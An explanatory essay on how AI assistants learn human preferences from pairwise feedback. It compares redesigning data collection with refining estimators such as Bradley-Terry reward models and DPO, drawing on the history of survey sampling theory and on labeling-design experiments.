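# Redesigning data collection versus refining estimators in learning human preferences

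## How preferences are learned from feedback and where errors enter

Developers train AI assistants partly on human judgments. A person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The developer gathers many thousands of these choices, fits a statistical model that predicts them, and then trains the assistant to give answers that score highly under the model. Researchers use the term "preference data" for records of these choices or of ratings that people give to answers.

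The method exists because most people can recognize a good answer, but nobody can write a formula for one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about an hour of human feedback, in which people compared pairs of video clips a second or two long. In some tasks, people found it easier to compare clips than to score each one.

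But the picks reflect what people value imperfectly. A judge may favor a long answer because it looks more helpful, or a confident answer that happens to be wrong, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. To remove such errors, a researcher can gather the feedback differently, or keep the data and improve the estimator, the rule or model that turns the data into an estimate of what people prefer. Following a single comparison from the prompt to the trained assistant helps show what each option can fix.

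### From one click to a trained model

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." The religious response, A, appeals to the user's faith, and the secular one, B, says healing takes time. Suppose a judge sees both and clicks on A. The dataset gains one row containing the prompt, the two responses and a mark for the winner.

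To turn such rows into scores, developers mostly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response to a prompt has a score r, and the chance that a judge picks A over B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The Elo system in chess uses the same idea to estimate the chance that one player beats another from the gap between their ratings.

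If 75% of judges who see the pair pick A, the odds are 3 to 1, and the score gap is the logarithm of the odds, log 3, or about 1.10. A gap of zero means an even split, and a gap of 2.20 means a 90% win rate. The individual scores have no meaning on their own. Scores of 1.10 and 0 fit these judges exactly as well as scores of 101.10 and 100, because adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to both scores doesn't change the gap.

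A reward model extends this scoring to responses that nobody has judged. It is a neural network, usually a language model with a modified last layer, which takes in a prompt and a response and puts out one number. The developer trains it to minimize the loss

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

averaged over all the comparisons. With the 75–25 split, a gap of zero gives an average loss of 0.69. A gap of 1.10 brings it down to 0.56, and a gap of 2.20 overshoots and takes it back up to 0.65. The minimum lies at log 3, so with enough data the fit reproduces the win rate in the data, whatever produced that win rate.

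A fitted gap of 1.10, which corresponds to judges choosing A 75% of the time, can arise in quite different ways. Three judges in four may firmly want A, the religious answer, while the fourth firmly wants the secular one, or every judge may waver and lean towards A. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that an annotator who picks A in 75% of contexts often does have a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They object that the same statistical reading also covers annotators who have no preference and answer only because the task requires it, and annotators whose choices follow the wording or the order of presentation.

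In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant to raise the average score. A penalty, weighted by a constant β, keeps the assistant close to its starting model, where the reward model's scores are more accurate. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model. For a given prompt, the best possible assistant under this objective gives each response with probability proportional to the starting model's probability times exp(r/β), where r is the response's score. Solving for r gives β times the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels because the loss depends only on the difference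 between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The developer can therefore replace the scores in the loss with these log ratios, multiplied by β, and train the assistant directly on the comparisons.

Both methods can magnify an error in the data. At the optimum, the odds of the assistant giving A rather than B change by a factor of exp(gap/β). With β at 1, a gap of log 3 triples the odds. With β at 0.1, the same gap multiplies them by 3^10, or about 59,000. If judges are actually evenly split but the data show 55% preferring A, the odds at β = 0.1 still shift towards A by a factor of more than seven.

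InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), is the standard example of RLHF on a language model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank model responses to prompts that came mostly from its customers. It trained a reward model on the rankings for about 33,000 prompts, then used the reward model to tune the assistant. Judges preferred the output of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to that of GPT-3, which had 175 billion, so imperfect feedback was evidently good enough to outweigh a hundredfold difference in size.

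### Choices before the click and after it

Much of what the reward model learns depends on decisions made before any fitting, including selection design, which is the choice of people, prompts and response pairs. Ouyang and colleagues picked contractors who did well on a screening test that measured, among other things, sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups. They took at most 200 prompts from any one customer, and more than 96% of the resulting data was in English.

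Their contractors also judged answers to other people's prompts, so they had to guess what the customer had wanted. Letting users judge answers to their own prompts removes the guesswork but creates another problem. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts who ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like them. The pooled data then overstate how much everyone else likes jargon. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, also mentions the worry that people will reward flattery when they judge answers to their own prompts.

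According to Lambert, practitioners commonly sample candidate responses from a recent version of the model in training, because models differ in writing style and a reward model performs best on text similar to its training data.

Instrument design covers what judges see, what question they answer, in what format and when. The question may be as short as "which response is more helpful?", but Ghafouri and colleagues observe that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. The format may be a simple choice, a ranking, a rating from 1 to 5 for each response, or a scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with or without a tie in the middle. Timing includes the order of the items, the pace of work and how long the judge has been working. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that the available datasets typically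 hold only the prompt, the responses and the verdict. Analysts therefore often lack the data to check whether tired judges chose differently.

The estimator includes everything done with the clicks after they are collected, starting with the choice of model. The researchers behind *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset from NVIDIA, used a scaled version of the Bradley-Terry loss, in which stronger stated preferences count for more, because it had outperformed the plain version in earlier work. They also trained reward models that write a critique of a response before scoring it. The weight given to each annotator also affects the result. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

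The estimated scores also depend on assumptions about noise. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a judge answers at random, because people occasionally make mistakes even when one option is far better. If 10% of the clicks in the worked example are random, an observed win rate of 75% implies a win rate of about 78% among the remaining clicks. The score gap then rises from 1.10 to 1.25, even though the judgments are the same.

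Some decisions involve both data collection and estimation. Christiano and colleagues let judges mark pairs they could not compare, which was part of the collection design, but then excluded those pairs when estimating preferences. Lambert reports that an early Anthropic project recorded preferences on an eight-point scale and reduced them to a win or a loss for training, which discarded the information about strength of preference.

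### One error of each kind

The grieving user's prompt shows how selection design can fail, because a judge can only pick a religious answer if one is on the screen. Zhang and colleagues took everyday prompts and sampled sets of four responses from each of 21 leading models, drawing each response independently, as is usual. Averaged across models, 15% of the sets contained a response that reflected traditional or religious values, and 30% contained one that put economic and physical security ahead of self-expression. Yet when they showed hand-picked responses to 15,000 people in five countries, a substantial share in every country leaned towards such answers. The models could write these answers when prompted for diversity, but rarely did so under independent sampling. More clicks of the same kind would not reveal how many people want an option that never appears, so the problem is one of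 identification rather than a shortage of data.

The clearest example of how instrument design affects labels is an experiment by Kern and colleagues, which Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) describe in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*. Labelers judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. They were randomly assigned to answer both questions on one screen or on two separate screens, so the screen design was the only systematic difference between the groups. The two-screen group marked more tweets as hateful and more as offensive, and models trained on its labels did better on several measures. Survey researchers would have predicted this pattern, since people who face a list of options tend to stop at the first reasonable ones.

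Not every detail of an instrument has such an effect. In another labeling experiment that Eckman and colleagues cite, half the labelers had a "don't know" button. Fewer than 3% used it, and the overall distribution of labels did not change.

Ouyang and colleagues ran into an error that came from the estimator. Their contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers first shuffled all the pairs into one large dataset, treating each as separate evidence. But the 36 pairs come from one person reading the same nine texts, and each text appears in eight pairs. The reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, matching its training examples at the expense of new ones. When the researchers kept all the pairs from a prompt together as a single training item, accuracy on held-out comparisons improved a great deal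 without any new judgments. Refining the estimator helps most in cases like this, where the data already contain the needed information.

### Random error, bias and a break-even point

Collecting more of the same data helps against some errors and does nothing about others. Bit by Bit's *The total survey error framework*, from a textbook on social research, explains the difference by asking the reader to imagine 1,000 repetitions of one survey. The results scatter, and the size of the scatter is the variance. Their average may also miss the truth, and the distance by which it misses is the bias. The usual measure of total error, the mean squared error, combines them:

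mean squared error = bias² + variance

The variance of a win rate p estimated from n independent judgments is p(1 − p)/n, which is largest, at 0.25/n, when opinion is evenly split. Collecting more judgments reduces this variance but not the bias.

Suppose a developer has ten million old comparisons that overestimate the win rate of one style of answer over another by five percentage points. With so much data, the variance is negligible, so the mean squared error is about 0.05², or 0.0025. An estimate from n new, unbiased judgments has a mean squared error of at most 0.25/n. This bound equals 0.0025 when n is 100, so about 100 unbiased judgments estimate the win rate as accurately as the ten million old comparisons.

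| Bias of the old dataset | Unbiased new judgments that match it |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 2,500 |
| 2 points | 625 |
| 5 points | 100 |
| 10 points | 25 |

Statisticians call the right-hand figure the effective sample size of the old data. The table seems to favor collecting new data, and the case is strong at five or ten points of bias. But it also shows the value of a good correction. If an analyst can remove three of the five points without adding much variance, the old dataset's effective sample size rises from 100 judgments to 625.

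*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) examined a real case, a survey that about 250,000 Facebook users answered each week during the COVID-19 pandemic. By May 2021 the survey overstated the share of vaccinated American adults by 17 percentage points, which made it about as informative on that question as a random sample of fewer than ten people (roughly nine by the formula above).

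The calculation depends heavily on the new data being unbiased, which careful collection does not guarantee. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands* compared two surveys of vaccination in India with official records. The large online survey, with about 25,000 responses, was off by 37 points on average, and the smaller designed survey, with about 2,700, was off by 14. If the old data have a bias of five points and the new judgments have a bias of three, the break-even point rises from 100 judgments to about 156. If the new judgments are also biased by five points, collecting more of them will never make them more accurate than the old data. A developer who uses the same contractors and the same interface again should expect a bias close to the old one.

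The calculation also concerns only a single number. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who ran the Facebook survey, replied to its critics that they had built it to track trends and compare places, not to estimate a national percentage. They calculated that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the US states by vaccination rate as well as the survey did on one of its worst days, and more than 70,000 early in the campaign. A bias that raises every state's rate by the same amount doesn't change the ranking. Reward models have a similar task, since they must rank many kinds of responses to many kinds of prompts. A hundred new judgments can estimate one win rate to within about five percentage points, but the same precision for each of a thousand kinds of prompt takes 100,000 judgments. Bias cancels out of the differences between scores if it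 raises all responses equally, but not if it depends on a feature of the response, such as its length.

The new judgments must also be independent, so a hundred pairs taken from three long rankings would not be enough. The developer also has to know how large the old bias is. The pollsters could check their surveys against official vaccination counts, but there is no official record of what people want from a chatbot, so the developer has to estimate the bias from new judgments that are more trustworthy than the old ones. This takes more judgments than the break-even figure suggests, because a sample of 100 has a standard error of five points, as large as the bias it is meant to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point bias at the conventional 5% significance level, the developer needs nearly 800 judgments.

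## Design-based and model-based inference in statistics

The break-even figures for new judgments hold only if those judgments are unbiased. Survey statisticians have argued since the 1930s about what justifies calling data unbiased, and their debate is an older version of the one over whether to redesign data collection or refine estimators.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a new version of its assistant to the old one on 1,000 logged prompts, but can pay for only 180 judgments. In design-based inference, the developer treats the verdict on each of the 1,000 prompts as fixed, though mostly unknown. The only randomness is in which prompts are judged, and the developer knows the probabilities because it controls the selection. In model-based inference, the developer treats the verdicts themselves as the result of a random process and assumes a form for that process.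 Aronow, Jang and Offer-Westort (2025), in *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach*, distinguish the two approaches by this source of randomness.

Design-based and model-based inference can give the same result. For a simple random sample, in which every set of 180 prompts has the same chance of selection, O'Neill (2024) derives the same confidence interval for an average both ways in *Unifying Design-Based and Model-Based Sampling Theory*. The results differ when some units are more likely than others to enter the sample, or when the sample wasn't selected at random.

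### Neyman's case for random selection

Early survey takers wanted a sample that looked like the population in miniature. In 1925 the International Statistical Institute let its members choose such a sample by judgment or at random. The Italian statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani used judgment to sample the 1921 census. They picked 29 of Italy's 214 districts so that the sample's averages on seven important variables almost exactly matched the national ones. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman showed that these districts differed substantially from the country on other important variables.

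*Three controversies in the history of survey sampling* (Brewer, 2014) describes Neyman's case against Gini and Galvani's method. Neyman argued mainly that matching a sample to the population on seven variables makes it representative on an eighth only if the eighth depends on the seven in the way the researcher assumes. Gini and Galvani had assumed wrongly, and random selection needs no such assumption. Neyman also pointed out that the work of matching had led them to choose a few large districts. A sample of about 1,200 of Italy's 8,354 communes would have been much more accurate.

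Random selection also made it possible to use confidence intervals, which Neyman had just invented. A 95% interval comes from a rule whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of the samples the researcher could have drawn. Rao (2011), in *Impact of Frequentist and Bayesian Methods on Survey Sampling Practice*, quotes Neyman's claim that this success rate holds for large samples "whatever the unknown properties of the finite population". When Arthur Bowley moved the vote of thanks for Neyman's paper, he wondered whether the method was a "confidence trick". He wanted the probability that the true value lies in the particular interval calculated, but Neyman's theory gives only the success rate of the rule. Bayesian statisticians still make the same complaint.

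Neyman's design-based approach nevertheless prevailed. The 1940 US census included extra questions for a one-in-twenty sample, and for about two decades afterward the approach had hardly any competition. When Brewer visited the Census Bureau in 1966 and tried to interest its leading statistician, Morris Hansen, in models, Hansen replied "We don't need models" and changed the subject.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

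Neyman had dropped the older rule that every unit must have the same chance of selection. In 1952 Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general estimator for unequal chances. If unit i has the value y_i and the selection probability π_i, then

estimated total = sum of y_i / π_i over the sampled units

A unit with a one-in-ten chance of selection stands for ten units, itself and nine others. This weighting gives an unbiased estimate of the population total. Unit i contributes y_i / π_i with probability π_i and zero otherwise, so its average contribution is its value, y_i. Adding these averages over the population gives the true total. The proof requires no assumption about the values, but every unit must have a known selection probability greater than zero.

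Suppose 900 of the developer's 1,000 prompts are everyday requests and 100 are medical. The developer wants a precise figure for medical prompts as well as an overall one, so it draws 90 of each kind at random. A is the new version's response and B is the old version's.

| | Everyday | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 900 | 100 |
| Prompts judged | 90 | 90 |
| Chance of selection | 0.1 | 0.9 |
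| Weight | 10 | 1.11 |
| Wins for A in the sample | 54 (60%) | 27 (30%) |
| Estimated wins among all prompts | 540 | 30 |

The raw win rate is 81 out of 180, or 45%. The weighted rate is 570 out of 1,000, or 57%, which is correct if A would win 60% of all everyday prompts and 30% of all medical ones. In the Bradley-Terry model, A's score is 0.20 below B's under the raw rate and 0.28 above it under the weighted rate, so an analyst who ignored the selection design would keep the wrong version of the assistant.

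The design that improves precision on medical prompts makes the overall estimate less precise. The weighted overall rate has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points, compared with about 3.3 for a simple random sample of 180 prompts.

### Royall's case for prediction

In 1970 Richard Royall attacked the whole framework. *The Model Based (Prediction) Approach to Finite Population Sampling Theory* starts from the observation that estimating a population's mean amounts to predicting the mean of the values outside the sample. Once the developer has its 180 verdicts, only the other 820 are in doubt. The developer chose the selection probabilities itself, and according to Brewer, statisticians of Royall's school ridiculed the idea that numbers chosen in this way could reveal anything about a population.

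The prediction approach solves the worked example without them. Suppose the model assumes that A has one win rate on everyday prompts and another on medical ones. It predicts 486 wins among the 810 everyday prompts that nobody judged and 3 among the 10 remaining medical prompts. With the 81 observed wins, the total is 570, or 57% again. A model with a single win rate for all prompts would give 45%. So the modeler, unlike the design-based statistician, has to notice that the type of prompt matters to get the right answer.

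Royall worked mainly with quantities that grow with the size of a unit, as a firm's sales grow with its workforce. The ratio model assumes that the expected value and variance of such a quantity y are both proportional to a known size x. The best estimate of the total of y is then the ratio of y to x in the sample, multiplied by the known total of x, regardless of how the units were selected. The best sample under such a model typically consists of the largest units, and in 1970 Royall recommended taking exactly those. Brewer compares reading this to seeing Neyman's paper stood on its head.

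By 1973 Royall had withdrawn the advice to sample the largest units, which would lead to badly wrong estimates if the ratio differed between large and small units. Royall instead recommended balanced samples, in which the average unit size, and ideally the spread of sizes, match those of the population. Gini and Galvani had wanted much the same kind of sample.

Opponents of the prediction approach admit that it has the advantage of allowing for the peculiarities of the sample actually drawn. A random sample can, by chance, include far too many large firms. The standard design-based interval averages over all the samples the researcher might have drawn, while a model can take this imbalance into account. Rao, who mostly sides with the design-based school, grants that inferences that do this may be more relevant.

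### A small error in a large sample

Hansen replied in 1983 with William Madow and Benjamin Tepping. They simulated a population that departed slightly from the ratio model and tested how well the model's estimates performed. *Generate an HMT population*, by Valliant, Dever and Kreuter, documents a program that recreates it. The average of y rises with x along a straight line, as in the ratio model, but the line doesn't pass through zero, and the variance grows with x to the power 1.5. The units are grouped by size into strata with about the same total of x, so the strata of large units contain few units. The sample includes a much larger share of the large units than of the small ones, as is common in business surveys.

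The expected value of y is 0.4 + 0.25x, and x averages 10, so the true mean of y is 2.9. The ratio model leaves out the 0.4, which is hard to see in the data because at a size of 15 the values of y scatter around the line with a standard deviation of about 1.9.

Rao reports that with samples of 100 units, the model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true mean only about 70% of the time. Hansen and colleagues also tried a model-assisted estimator, which applies the selection weights to both y and x before taking the ratio. Its intervals contained the true mean 94.4% of the time.

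Suppose the sample, with its surplus of large units, has an average size of 15. Its average y should then be about 4.15. The model divides 4.15 by 15 and multiplies by the population's average size of 10, which gives 2.77, nearly 5% too low. A larger sample doesn't help, because the shortfall stays the same while the interval shrinks around the wrong number. Weighting brings the sample averages of y and size back to roughly 2.9 and 10, so the estimate is right even though the model is still wrong.

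Royall's side had two answers. Brewer gives the obvious one, that a balanced sample would have prevented the distortion. If the average size in the sample is 10, the average y is about 2.9 and the ratio estimate is correct. But this answer defends the model by improving the sample, so it does little to support analysis over design.

Roderick Little gave the other answer in the same year, arguing that modelers should use only models whose estimates converge on the true value under the design in use. A model that gives each stratum its own mean would meet that condition here, just as giving each type of prompt its own win rate did in the worked example. Rao doubts that this is always possible, since nobody seems to have found a suitable model underlying some of the estimators that agencies routinely use. Even where Little's approach works, it gives up part of Royall's position, because the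 modeler has to build the selection design into the model.

Which approach is better depends partly on sample size. Brewer concludes that a good model does better in small samples, but that unless the model holds exactly, Horvitz-Thompson is always more efficient beyond some sample size. In the worked example, the single-rate model is badly wrong, with a bias of 12 points. With 90 judgments of each type, its typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is 12.3 points, against 4.4 for the weighted rate. With only five judgments of each type, the wrong model is slightly more accurate, with a typical error of 19.1 points against 19.8.

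### Basu's elephants

The best-known criticism of the Horvitz-Thompson estimator is the circus example in Basu (1971). A circus owner wants to estimate the total weight of 50 elephants by weighing one. Three years ago Sambo was of average weight, and the trainer thinks he still is, so the owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50. The circus statistician objects that a hand-picked sample cannot give an unbiased estimate. They compromise on a random draw that selects Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the other 49 elephants with probability 1/4,900.

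The draw picks Sambo, and the owner is happy. But the Horvitz-Thompson estimator divides Sambo's weight y by 99/100, which gives 100y/99 for the whole herd. If Sambo weighs 4 tonnes, the estimate for all 50 elephants is 4.04 tonnes. The owner asks what would have happened if the draw had picked Jumbo, the biggest elephant. The statistician would have multiplied Jumbo's weight by 4,900, so if Jumbo weighs 6 tonnes, the estimate would have been 29,400 tonnes.

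The estimator is unbiased because, over many draws, the tiny estimates from Sambo and the occasional enormous ones from the other elephants average out to the correct total. But the owner will make only one draw, and every possible draw gives an absurd estimate.

The Bayesian statistician Dennis Lindley thought the example destroyed design-based theory. Rao disagreed in a 2005 article in Statistics Canada's *Survey Methodology*, arguing that the conditions for using the estimator properly had been clear for years. The estimator performs well when the selection probabilities are roughly proportional to the values, but the elephants weigh about the same and Sambo's probability is 4,851 times that of any other. For such designs, Jaroslav Hájek proposed in 1971 dividing the weighted total by the sum of the weights and multiplying by the number of units. With one elephant sampled, this gives 50y,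 the same as the owner's estimate.

Rao's reply is fair, but a statistician must already have some idea of how the values vary to know that a design is bad. Rao's example is a farm survey that selects farms in proportion to their size. The weights work well for crops, since larger farms grow more of them, but badly for poultry, which may have little to do with farm size. A developer could have the same problem with prompts. If it judged 90 medical prompts and one everyday prompt, the everyday prompt would have a weight of 900, and the estimated win rate would be 93% or 3% depending on how that prompt was judged.

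### What selection probabilities leave to models

In *Bayes, buttressed by design-based ideas, is the best overarching paradigm*, Little (2022) argues that the design-based approach is too narrow for the surveys people run. One problem is small samples, because the approach's guarantees hold only as the sample grows. Suppose ten judges compare two responses and all ten pick A. The standard formula estimates the spread from the observed proportion, which gives zero, so the 95% interval runs from 100% to 100%. A Bayesian who starts by treating every win rate as equally likely gets a more sensible interval, from about 72% to just under 100%. Government agencies face the same problem when they need figures for small districts. Even Rao recommends models in that case, because they let each district's estimate draw on data from the others.

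Design-based inference has limits besides sample size. Some people in a random sample refuse to answer, with probabilities the survey's designer didn't set, and others answer wrongly. Little notes that handling either problem takes a model. Rao agrees, but adds that good design keeps the reliance on models to a minimum. More and more samples also aren't random, because random ones are slow and expensive to collect. An analyst can estimate each person's chance of taking part and then proceed as if the sample were random, as some pollsters do to correct opt-in polls, but those estimates also come from a model.

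Little still gives design a role. In calibrated Bayes, the analyst draws inferences from a Bayesian model but chooses the model so that its 95% intervals would also contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. To achieve this, the analyst includes the strata and weights as variables and adds a layer to the model for any clusters, such as several answers from one household. Little (2003) had already suggested in *To Model or Not to Model* that models which account for the design and make few other assumptions can be both reliable and efficient.

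This seems the most defensible position in the dispute, though it requires detailed data. Rao notes that analysts often don't know all the variables that governed selection, and that a model containing all of them can become unwieldy. The sparse records in most preference datasets make this harder still, because analysts can't build an unrecorded selection design into a model.

### Rubin on design before outcomes

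The slogan "design trumps analysis" comes from the neighboring field of causal inference. In *For Objective Causal Inference, Design Trumps Analysis*, Rubin (2008) defines design as everything a researcher does with data before seeing any outcomes. In a randomized trial, design naturally comes first because the researcher assigns treatments before any outcomes exist. Rubin wants researchers to follow the same order with observational data. He wants them to remove the outcomes from the file, work out who decided which people got the treatment and why, and form groups in which treated and untreated people look alike. They should look at the outcomes only after completing these steps.

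One of Rubin's examples compares death rates among men who smoke cigarettes and men who smoke cigars or pipes. The cigarette smokers are younger on average, so a raw comparison suggests nearly the opposite of the right conclusion. The analyst divides the men into nine age groups without seeing the death data. Within these groups, the death rate is about 50% higher on average for cigarette smokers. With the outcomes visible, the analyst could have tried different groupings until the answer looked right.

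Survey statisticians such as Neyman and Hansen were arguing about how units get into a sample, whereas Rubin is concerned with how the units in a study come to receive one treatment or another. A study can get one of these right and the other wrong. Rubin describes six randomized trials which found that, for less severe breast cancer, survival was about the same after removal of the tumor alone as after removal of the breast. The trials handled assignment well, but US government auditors worried about selection, because the patients and surgeons in the trials might have been unlike those in general practice. The auditors checked about 5,000 cases from a cancer registry, and the results broadly agreed with the trials.

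Rubin's slogan does not always favor new data either. His notion of design includes much statistical modeling of data that others collected, as long as the outcomes stay hidden. He even accepts that a careful study of existing records can be better than a randomized trial in which most patients ignore their assigned treatment. But when a dataset lacks the variables that drove treatment decisions, Rubin writes that "no amount of fancy analysis can salvage an inadequate data base" without strong scientific knowledge.

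Both distinctions apply to preference data. A developer that randomly varies the length of responses will learn how length affects the judges it hired, but not whether those judges resemble its users. If it instead uses a random sample of its users as judges, it solves that problem but can't tell whether they picked a response for its length or its accuracy.

### What carries over to preference learning

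Some developer tasks are classic survey problems. The developer can estimate how often users would prefer the new assistant across last month's prompts by sampling from the complete list with known probabilities and weighting the results. But the theory requires every unit to have some chance of selection, so no weighting scheme can make up for responses that never reach a judge, such as the missing religious answers to the grieving user.

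Random selection doesn't correct the bias from a misleading question. If the wording of the question adds five points to A's win rate, the estimate in the worked example moves from 57% to 62%, and it would still be 62% if people judged all 1,000 prompts. Aronow and colleagues point out that survey samplers usually assume a unit's answer doesn't depend on which other units are asked or how the question is asked. Both parts of this assumption can fail with preference data, since a judge's opinion of one response may depend on the ten that came before it.

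Each census interviewer shifts answers in a particular way. The resulting error shrinks with more interviewers, but not with more households per interviewer. Rao notes that when there are few interviewers, this error can outweigh all the others. After a study of the 1950 census found that the error was large for small areas, the Census Bureau moved towards forms that people filled in themselves and returned by mail. A developer with 40 contractors has a similar problem, because having each of them judge more prompts won't average out their shared or individual habits.

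The survey dispute is least helpful on prediction. Horvitz and Thompson's formula estimates a total for a fixed list, but a reward model has to score responses that nobody has judged. That requires a model, so on this point Royall's view fits preference learning better than Neyman's. Weights are still useful, though. Survey analysts also fit regressions in which each unit counts in proportion to its weight, and weighting the Bradley-Terry loss this way approximates the fit that the developer would have obtained from judgments on all 1,000 prompts. The effect of weighting depends on the reward model. One that can distinguish medical prompts from everyday ones will learn both win rates with or without weights, but one that can't will favor B unless the developer weights the data.

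But a reward model needs more than a correct average. Suppose A wins 90% of the time on half of the everyday prompts and 30% on the other half. A model that predicts 60% for all of them gets the average right because its errors cancel, but the developer can't use it to choose the better response to each prompt. In RLHF the errors may not cancel, because training shifts the assistant toward the responses that score highest, including those that the reward model overrates. The ratio model in the 1983 simulation failed because the sample overrepresented large units and the fitted line was slightly off for the rest. The problem is harder for a reward model because the assistant's new responses were never on the list from which the developer drew its sample.

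## The case for changing how feedback is collected

Selection weights and statistical models both take the recorded choices as given. The case for redesign starts from a doubt about the choices themselves, which may owe more to the screen in front of the judge than to anything the judge wants. The argument runs as follows:

1. People's answers depend on how researchers ask the question.
2. Some answers express no preference, because people often answer even when they have no opinion.
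3. If each judge answers each question only once, no estimator can separate those answers from real preferences.
4. Researchers should therefore check that they have measured preferences before they model them, by repeating some questions or varying their form.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, made an early version of this argument. They expected different ways of asking questions to interact differently with human biases, and thought only experiments on people could show which ways of asking give good answers. Eckman and colleagues added theory and evidence from survey research. Ghafouri and colleagues went furthest, arguing that the field has its priorities backwards because it perfects algorithms while neglecting the validity of the data they depend on.

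*On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, by Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, also criticizes how researchers test new methods. Studies with real people are expensive, so many researchers use synthetic feedback, which a program generates from a known reward function. This feedback has none of the errors people make when they get tired or misread the task, so a method that does well with it may still fail with people.

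### How the screen changes the answer

Eckman and colleagues break answering into four steps: understanding the question, recalling what is relevant, forming a judgment, and fitting that judgment to one of the options. Each step can go wrong. For example, survey respondents often ignore definitions they have to click on or hover over to see. OpenAI's labeling screen for InstructGPT put extra information for three of its questions behind links or pop-ups, but Eckman and colleagues knew of no research on whether hiding information this way affects labels.

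The main experimental evidence comes from the hate speech experiment in *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), described earlier as a comparison of one screen with two. The experiment included five designs. The researchers randomly assigned 917 people to the designs, collected three labels per tweet for 3,000 tweets under each design, and trained a separate set of classifiers on each set of labels. Each accuracy figure below is the mean of the accuracy on tweets with the label and the accuracy on tweets without it, and the test labels come from all five designs.

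| Design | Labeled offensive | Labeled hateful | Accuracy, offensive | Accuracy, hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
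| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

The single screen produced the fewest hate speech and offensive language labels, and the worst classifier for offensive language. But its hate speech classifier outperformed one of the two-screen classifiers, and the differences in accuracy were small. Training and testing on labels from the same design gave no advantage. Kern and colleagues concluded that no design was clearly superior. Eckman and colleagues later interpreted the results less cautiously.

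Kern and colleagues report an earlier experiment by members of the same group. People who answered both questions on one screen called 40.0% of tweets offensive, while those who used two screens called 35.4% or 33.8% offensive, depending on the order. Splitting the task lowered the rate in that experiment but raised it in the next. Both experiments show that screen design affects the answers, but a developer couldn't use them to predict whether a new design would raise or lower the rate.

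In the latest follow-up, *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same human labels. Once they allowed for the choice of design, the variance in the estimated share of offensive or hateful tweets was 13 to 15 times what sampling alone would give. By that measure, 3,000 tweets estimate the share about as precisely as 200 to 230 would if sampling were the only source of error. They also had seven language models label the tweets under 12 designs. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was typically 0.91 when they reran the same design and 0.76 when they changed it. Putting both questions together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 percentage points but raised the share that the models called offensive by 2.7. A developer therefore can't test a new screen on language models and assume that people will react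 the same way.

Reiter and colleagues did not train classifiers, so the evidence that instrument design affects trained models still comes largely from the 2023 experiment. Both studies also examined labels for tweets, and choices between two chatbot responses could be more or less sensitive to instrument design.

There is some evidence that choices between responses are stable in the aggregate. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its judgments into random halves and estimated preferences from each half. The split-half reliability was 0.975 when the ads were labeled and 0.966 when they weren't, so these preferences are not just noise. But the judgments in both halves were collected through the same interface, and the reliability would be just as high if that interface had biased every judge in the same direction.

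### Answers without a settled preference

The idea that people answer questions on which they have no opinion goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 compared the same people's answers to the same political questions at different times. Ghafouri and colleagues recount that on several issues the correlation was so low that many respondents might as well have answered at random. People give these answers, known as non-attitudes, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The answers don't predict what people do or fit with their other views.

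It is unclear how far this applies to AI feedback. Converse's respondents had to produce an opinion on public policy, whereas a labeler has two concrete texts to compare. Ghafouri and colleagues grant that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They also note that adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can change the results dramatically. But few labelers used the "don't know" button in the experiment described earlier, which is evidence against widespread non-attitudes in that task. Paid labelers may, however, be reluctant to admit they have no view.

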